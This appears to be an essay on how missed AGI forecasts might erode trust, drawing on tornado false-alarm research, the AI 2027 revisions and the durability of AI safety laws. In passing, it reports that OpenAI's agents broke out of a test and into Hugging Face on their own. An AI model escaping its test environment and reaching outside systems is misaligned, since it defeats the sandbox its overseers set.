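The best evidence on how false alarms affect trust and behavior comes from weather forecasting. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in the early 2010s were false alarms, which gave researchers many cases to study.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, other things being equal. The effect is large, but the evidence is indirect because casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

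Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of each event about what they had done after a recent warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. The results imply that a ten-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate reduces the odds of taking action by about 18%. But 65% of respondents thought false alarms were very rare in their area, although the true rate was above one half in most areas. People who don't notice false alarms seem unlikely to distrust forecasters because of them, so something else may explain part of the difference between counties.

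Other researchers have found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people in the southeastern United States protected themselves. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Earlier work on hurricanes and floods had mostly found no cry-wolf effect either. Frequent false alarms may well make people less careful about tornadoes, but the evidence is too mixed to treat this as a general law.

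Warning people less often also has a drawback. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have since begun requiring stronger evidence before they issue a warning, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, so the Weather Service could not expect to save lives by improving one while worsening the other.

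### Experiments with salt and tokens

In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the false-alarm rate and keep everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide whether to salt a town's roads on winter nights. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, has the fullest account and analyzes the decisions of 354 students over 60 simulated nights each. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

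Most students received a recommendation from a computer program. LeClerc varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program recommended salt, and also showed some students the probability. The costs in the table are expected costs per night, which don't depend on luck.

| Chance of freezing at which the program recommends salt | False alarms, as a share of recommendations | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Cost with recommendation only | Cost with probability added |
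|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who received the most false alarms did no better than a control group that saw only the temperature forecast. Both groups averaged $1,084. This is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, although raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to students' costs, their trust or how often they followed the advice. At 40%, the program missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Adding the probability helped much more than reducing false alarms. The experiment can't show what happens when false alarms are rare, because more than half of the recommendations were false alarms in every group.

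Another of LeClerc's experiments gives more support to the cry-wolf argument. Students who first saw a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. Students who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more, even when the forecasts were poor, perhaps because a forecast that gave a 30% chance of freezing seems less wrong when the night stays above freezing.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared flat recommendations with probabilities in a game that 240 students played for 100 rounds. In each round, players could pay a fixed number of tokens or risk losing 100. Flat recommendations worked well when the recommended action was usually the best one, but less well when players had to depart from it, because they stopped believing the recommendations after false alarms. Probabilities were better at persuading players to change course, and giving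 players both a recommendation and a probability captured most of the advantages of each. Governments would have to depart from what they usually do to act on a warning about AGI, so this is some reason to expect a flat forecast such as "AGI in 2027" to be unpersuasive after an earlier forecast has proved wrong.

### How far AI forecasts resemble weather warnings

A tornado warning lasts about an hour at most, and people in some counties hear enough of them to learn how often the forecasters are right. AGI will arrive at most once, so a forecaster who names the wrong year can't win back trust by correctly predicting a second arrival. People also learn much less from one miss than from a long record of false alarms, but they may not wait for a long record before they stop listening. In one of LeClerc's experiments, students followed the program's advice for an average of only three nights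 before giving up on it.

The people responding are different too. A family decides in minutes whether to go to the basement. Government officials have months to ask a forecaster about the reasoning, and a law they pass stays in force until somebody repeals it. Professional advisers should be better than students at telling an unlucky forecast from a careless one, but politicians also have to defend their decisions to voters who heard only the predicted date.

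Missed AGI forecasts become more like false weather warnings when forecasters repeat them. The *AI 2027* group now updates its forecasts several times a year. If it announced in 2028 that AGI was likely in 2029, and in 2030 that it was likely in 2031, the public's experience would be much like that of people in a county with a high false-alarm rate. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2045, there could be many such announcements, so the weather evidence becomes more relevant the longer AGI takes.

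AI forecasters can earn trust before AGI arrives by making smaller predictions that people can check. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years of AI, and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who later helped write *AI 2027*, considers it mostly right. Two of its errors were to predict events too late. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022.

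### When 2027 was "postponed"

The first real test came in November 2025, when Kokotajlo wrote that AI progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science", responded at once in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, arguing that US policy and much of the economy rested on a myth about imminent AGI. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled.

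Krishnan's reaction is the clearest sign that the forecasters lost some trust among policymakers when they revised their forecast. But the account of his reaction is secondhand, from someone who wanted the scenario discredited, and Krishnan did not stay in the job for long. In June 2026 he announced that he would leave at the end of the month, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). If AGI takes until 2040, hardly any of the officials who heard the 2027 forecast will still be in office. Their successors won't feel misled themselves, but they may have heard that people once expected AGI in 2027 and were wrong.

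Distrust over a missed forecast does spread to people who didn't make it, at least among critics. Marcus's 2026 post *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes the writer Casey Mock's claim that the predictions of "the doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". That claim lumps Ord, whose median is 2038, together with people who expected AGI in 2027. But two of the best-known skeptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguished the forecast from the forecasters. They published their joint policy statement with three of the *AI 2027* writers in the same month that Kokotajlo announced the longer forecast.

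Marcus also argues that short forecasts did harm before anyone had missed a date, because talk of imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity, helped them raise money and convinced the White House that it had to have the technology. Marcus fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive, but regards the enrichment of AI companies as the biggest consequence so far. This argument is probably partly right, since Aschenbrenner's manuscript openly argued for winning a race. But it is hard to say how much outside forecasters contributed, because the companies were making similar predictions themselves. In early 2025 Amodei wrote that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

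Political events over the following year don't suggest that the revision did lasting damage. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for help with pacing, and members of Congress made three serious proposals. This is a weak test, because the forecasts began to shorten again within months and that summer's break-ins gave politicians a separate reason to worry. A missed 2027 forecast followed by ten uneventful years would damage the forecasters' reputation much more.

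In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article on a federal technology news site, reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The forecasters evidently still had an audience, but many people had already heard that date once and then heard that it had been postponed. If AGI doesn't arrive until the late 2030s, they will have less patience with a third announcement.

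### How much a quiet year should count

*AI 2027* has a good defense against the charge that it was wrong in 2025. Its forecasters had said from the start that their medians were later than 2027, and had published probabilities for a range of dates. The AI Futures Project has also listed Kokotajlo's past medians back to 2018, when his median was around 2070. Publishing that record shows that they aren't hiding mistakes, and some of the later revisions moved the date earlier while others moved it later.

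The absence of AGI by a given date is only weak evidence against a forecaster who thought it unlikely to arrive by then. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of a 27% chance of AGI by 2028 and a skeptic's forecast of 3%. If 2028 ends without AGI, the listener should reduce the weight on Kokotajlo's forecast from 50% to 43% (0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.97)). If Kokotajlo had given a 90% chance, the weight should fall to 9%.

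The forecasts of November 2026 could lose more credibility. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that doesn't happen, a listener who gave equal weight to their forecast and a skeptic's 3% should lower the weight on theirs from 50% to between 40% and 27%. They also called a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, citing evidence that AI was accelerating research five months ahead of their own scenario. If no such system appears that year and nobody has slowed development, people should trust their methods less.

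It can be hard to tell how confident a forecaster was. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, while others are less clear. The post argues that the prediction will probably be plainly false by the middle of 2027. If that happens, people will argue about what Anthropic meant, and the company will get little credit for any doubts it had.

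Skeptics miss forecasts too, but their mistakes attract less mockery. Marcus wrote in November 2025 that AGI would not arrive in President Trump's second term, which could still prove false before January 2029. In the summer of 2025, he had also said he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models acted without human intervention. About a year later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face by themselves. Todd found that expert and public forecasts had erred in the same direction.

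### The cost of keeping quiet

A forecaster who thinks AGI might arrive in two years could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. Like raising the threshold in LeClerc's experiment to 40%, this would reduce false alarms, but governments might get no warning before AGI arrived.

Suppose, for illustration, that a public warning makes governments 10 percentage points more likely to act in time if AGI comes soon, but that the missed forecast makes them less likely to act in time if AGI comes late. With a 30% chance that AGI comes soon, the warning is worth giving unless the missed forecast would lower the chance of timely action later by more than about 4 points. With a 10% chance, the limit is only about 1 point.

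Nobody has measured either effect for AI, so we can't tell from the numbers whether loud warnings have been a good idea. The numbers do show that even a small loss of trust matters when early arrival is unlikely. They also show that forecasters can make it worthwhile to mention a 10% chance of early arrival by wording the warning so that a miss loses them less trust.

### Taking a delay as proof of safety

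The cry-wolf argument is about people wrongly losing trust in a warning. A related mistake is to think a danger has passed because it did not arrive on the most publicized date. Marcus began the post about the postponement with "the good news is that you can rest more easily", although he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety and that 10 to 20 years isn't a lot of time.

A year or two without AGI is little reassurance, as Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast shows. He gave a 27% chance of AGI by 2028 and about 50% by 2030. If 2028 ends without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next two years becomes 23 ÷ 73, or about 32%. Someone who accepted his forecast should then worry more about 2029 and 2030 than they had about the nearly three years before. A much longer delay would be reassuring, because it would suggest that the whole forecast was too early.

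A later date for AGI is also weak evidence about the dangers of less capable AI. Newspapers reported the delay in January 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face came six months later. A government that had dropped its plans for incident reporting because the forecast for AGI had moved to the 2030s would have made a mistake even if the new date was right.

### Wording a forecast so that it survives a miss

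The simplest improvement is to give a range of dates with probabilities. A forecaster with Kokotajlo's early 2026 views could have said:

> "There is about a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2028 and an even chance by 2030, but it may not come until after 2050."

If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, nobody can fairly say that the forecaster promised it. The drawback is that a busy politician may hear "one in four" as "probably not". In LeClerc's experiments, when the chance of freezing was around 20%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only the temperature, even though salting was worthwhile. Adding a recommendation fixed most of this problem, and Bolton and Katok also found that the combination worked well. A warning should therefore say what the probability justifies:

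> "There is a 10% chance of AGI next year, which is high enough that the government should start building a secure data center now."

Stating conditions protects a forecaster whose warning succeeds. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. When very little went wrong on January 1, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. If governments impose a pause in 2027 and AGI doesn't arrive, people may say the same about AI. Lifland and colleagues dealt with this by assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but a forecaster could use so vague a phrase to excuse almost any miss. A better condition says in advance what would count:

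> "A superhuman AI researcher will probably exist by the end of 2027, unless the leading companies cut the share of computing power they use for AI research by at least half before July."

Observable milestones let people check a forecast before the event it predicts. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* in early 2026 because it made many specific predictions about 2025. They estimated how far progress had fallen behind the scenario, which was much more useful than knowing only that AGI had not arrived. Redwood Research also predicted that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled research engineer a full working day. METR's 27-hour time horizon suggests that AI has already passed that mark, at least on test tasks that are cleaner than real work.

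A forecaster should also say what a missed milestone would change. A time horizon of 160 hours makes a good test, because public models will reach it in 2027 only if progress stays close to its present pace. A useful forecast could therefore be:

> "We expect a public model to reach a time horizon of 160 hours by the end of 2027. If none does, we will make our median date for AGI at least a year later."

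Kokotajlo and colleagues have published updates to their *AI 2027* forecast, and they subtitled the April 2026 one "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But many more people see the title, which contains a year, than read a footnote or a quarterly update. Forecasters who want to be believed in 2035 should either leave the year out of their titles or include two years.

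## Whether safety laws survive when AGI does not arrive

If AGI doesn't arrive when forecast, the public may trust forecasters less, but opponents of an AI safety law would still have to repeal it, defeat it in court or cut the budget of the agency that enforces it. A law from 2025 could therefore still be in force in 2045, long after people had forgotten the forecasts that made its supporters hurry. It could also disappear within a year or two for reasons unrelated to AGI.

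### Why some laws last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms, in areas from taxes to airline deregulation, after Congress passed them. The reforms that lasted had broken up the institutions behind the old policy. After Congress deregulated the airlines, for example, it closed the board that had controlled fares and routes, so airlines that wanted the old rules back had no agency to lobby. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) notes that Patashnik chose reforms that served the general public and had no powerful interest groups behind them. Most AI safety laws also serve the general public and lack such backing.

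Policies also last longer when companies make hard-to-reverse investments that assume the policy will continue, Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a US think tank. Policies tend to be vulnerable when they bring small benefits to many people and large, early losses to a few. A public health rule that slightly reduces the spread of disease may do a lot of good, but few people campaign for it because they can't tell whether it helped them. A law that slightly lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe has the same problem, while the few companies it covers know what it costs them.

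Patashnik also cites research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell on how long federal programs last. In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4–5% chance of ending or changing substantially, and a 1% chance of ending. At that rate, 34–40% of programs would end or change substantially within the decade. About 15% end within 20 years. An AI law with those odds would probably outlast an eighteen-year wait for AGI, though perhaps not in its original form. This is a rough guide, since many federal programs pay people who will fight to keep them.

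In *Congress in Reverse*, the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead examined 111 notable repeals between 1877 and 2012. According to Patashnik's review, Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020), they found that repeal is most likely when a united party wins Congress after a long time in the minority. Laws passed with votes from both parties are safer than those one party passed alone. The risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes, then drops sharply. If state laws follow the same pattern, SB 53 will be most vulnerable around 2035, which is also when critics would have their best argument against it if AGI still had not arrived.

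Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that laws gain public support once they pass. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research on referendums, finds no sign that people change their minds in response to a policy. The explanation that best fits the data is that people lose interest after the vote. That would help AI laws survive a long wait for AGI, because few politicians would bother to repeal a law that nobody was talking about.

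But a law that survives because nobody is paying attention to it can still lose its funding. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own technology think tank, without repealing the statute that created it. If the same happened to an AI law, companies could still be filing reports that the government has no staff to read.

This research suggests that an AI law is more likely to survive if it has organized supporters who benefit from it, the agency running it has enough money, companies have already spent money on complying, and its justification would still hold if AGI came late.

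### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order's opening section cites fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. It doesn't mention AGI, and almost all of its reasons would have applied equally well in 2035.

The order also led to the proposed reporting rule for the makers of the most advanced models. Winter and Bullock write that the companies did not object to the basic idea when the Commerce Department asked for comments. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order, and the government later abandoned it.

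The change of president explains the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI much better than a change in AGI forecasts does, since Amodei and others were predicting extremely powerful AI within two or three years at the time. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it along with dozens of Biden's other orders. He didn't need a vote in Congress, which is the main reason executive orders are poorly suited to policies that have to last.

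The Trump administration did keep the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, though it changed the institute's mission somewhat. The Commerce Department had set up the institute within days of the order, and by 2025 it had staff, a budget and working relationships with AI companies.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047's findings justify the bill by warning that future AI could help people create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. In his veto message of September 2024, Governor Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for harmless purposes. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Neither text says that AGI is imminent, and Newsom didn't cite AGI being far away as a reason for the veto.

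Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law's findings cite hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible dangers of advanced AI, again without a date for AGI. Newsom said the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. Between the veto and the signing, a group of experts he had convened recommended more transparency. SB 53 also required much less of companies, because it dropped SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

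Many of SB 1047's most active supporters expected AGI soon. If their forecasts prove wrong, opponents could use them against SB 53, even though its text never mentions such forecasts. It would still be harder to persuade a legislature that SB 53 had lost its purpose than if its findings had predicted superintelligence by 2030.

SB 53 is also partly protected because other lawmakers have copied it. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Great American AI Act took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws contain substantially identical ones. Congress could override the California law and still keep much of what it requires.

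### Federal attempts to override state laws

After the Senate voted down the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, its supporters tried to put a similar block into the annual defense bill, but Republican leaders dropped it. The White House then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three steps:

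- On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denies some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

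The stated reasons for the December order were competition with other countries and the difficulty of complying with fifty sets of state rules. They did not include AGI being too distant to worry about. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's November revision would instead set a federal minimum and let stronger state laws stand.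 Democrats take over the House in January, so Congress looks less likely to override the state laws than it did in the summer.

Colorado's law lost much of its force anyway. The state's 2024 AI Act was meant mainly to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a weaker law based on notifying people, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. The privacy center says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already postponed the original act, so companies never had to comply with it.

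That is also true of the federal reporting rule, whereas SB 53 took effect on schedule and is still in force. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit Patashnik's view that a law is safer once companies have adapted to it. They don't test whether a justification tied to a date would have made things worse, because none of these measures had one.

### Party control and industry pressure

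A skeptic could say that the reasons for a law hardly matter, and that it survives if the right party is in power or the industry doesn't mind it. The table compares this view with the idea that a law's survival depends on AGI forecasts.

| Event | Does party control explain it? | Does industry pressure explain it? | Do AGI forecasts explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes the 2023 order | Yes | Partly | No |
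| California rejects SB 1047 and adopts SB 53 | No, the governor and the majority party were the same | Largely, since SB 53 asked less of companies | No |
| The Senate rejects the moratorium 99–1 | No, Republicans had the majority | No, many technology companies wanted it | No |
| Colorado weakens its own law | No, Democrats ran the state throughout | Largely, along with federal pressure | No |
| The Trump administration starts controlling model releases in 2026 | No, the president was the same | No | Perhaps slightly |

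Party control clearly explains only the first case. Industry pressure is a better explanation. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that an industry group planned to spend millions of dollars to keep Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. But New York's governor still signed the act in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order against state laws and weeks after Kokotajlo publicly lengthened his forecast.

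The last case is the strongest evidence against the skeptic's view. According to Bullock, the administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, then changed its approach after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April 2026. On June 12 it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration now does. Within a year and a half of revoking the order behind a mild reporting rule, the president was supervising AI more strictly than his predecessor had.

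Some AGI forecasts also became shorter that spring, which may have contributed. But the administration mainly worried about what an existing model could do to computer systems, and it would have worried about that even if AGI were twenty years away. Party and industry matter a great deal, but an alarming demonstration can overcome both. During a long wait for AGI, the laws' supporters may depend more on such demonstrations than on any forecast.

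### Obsolete laws that survive

The features that help a good law survive also help a useless one survive. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. The 1992 law on home audio recording, for example, is obsolete but still in force. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects much of this decade's legislation to apply to far more advanced AI, "to paradoxical effects".

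This could happen with Illinois's audits. AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law doesn't explicitly give a state agency the power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. If audits cost $100 million a year, the earlier high estimate, auditing firms would have earned about $1 billion from the law after ten years. They would have a good reason to defend it to state lawmakers, whether or not the audits had found any problems.

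The companies might not object to keeping these laws. Bullock notes that xAI already complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. A company that can comply with so little effort has little reason to fight the law. Developers' payments will protect New York's new office from budget cuts, and because of those payments, closing the office would save taxpayers very little.

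An obsolete disclosure law would waste some money and staff time. An obsolete licensing system would do far more harm, because every new model would have to wait for approval under tests that no longer measured anything important. It is therefore reasonable to make measures hard to repeal if they would do little harm once obsolete, and easier to end if they would do more. Legislators can also put the lasting parts of a law, such as an agency's powers and an employee's right to report a danger, into the statute and leave technical definitions to rules that officials can revise.

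### Justifications that don't depend on a date

The safest justification for a law is harm that has already happened. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit against OpenAI, alleges that the company misled and endangered the public. A court can decide whether that is true without forecasting anything. Laws on incident reporting and whistleblowers can be justified by the same events, even if AGI hasn't arrived by 2045.

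The abilities of existing models are nearly as good a reason for a safety law, though this reason may weaken as defenders patch their software. Legislators can also say that they need information because nobody knows how AI will develop, which remains true as long as AI keeps changing. A conditional reason, such as the danger that would follow if AI took over AI research, also holds if AGI is delayed. A prediction that AGI will arrive by 2028 can be publicly proven wrong on a known date, and it adds little to the case for a law that any of these other reasons supports.

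But legislators can't make every policy independent of timelines by rewriting its preamble. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good reason to require incident reports, but it wouldn't persuade many people to accept an eighteen-year pause. The more a measure costs each year, the more its supporters need to show that a much greater danger is coming, and the harder it is for them to avoid predicting when it will arrive.
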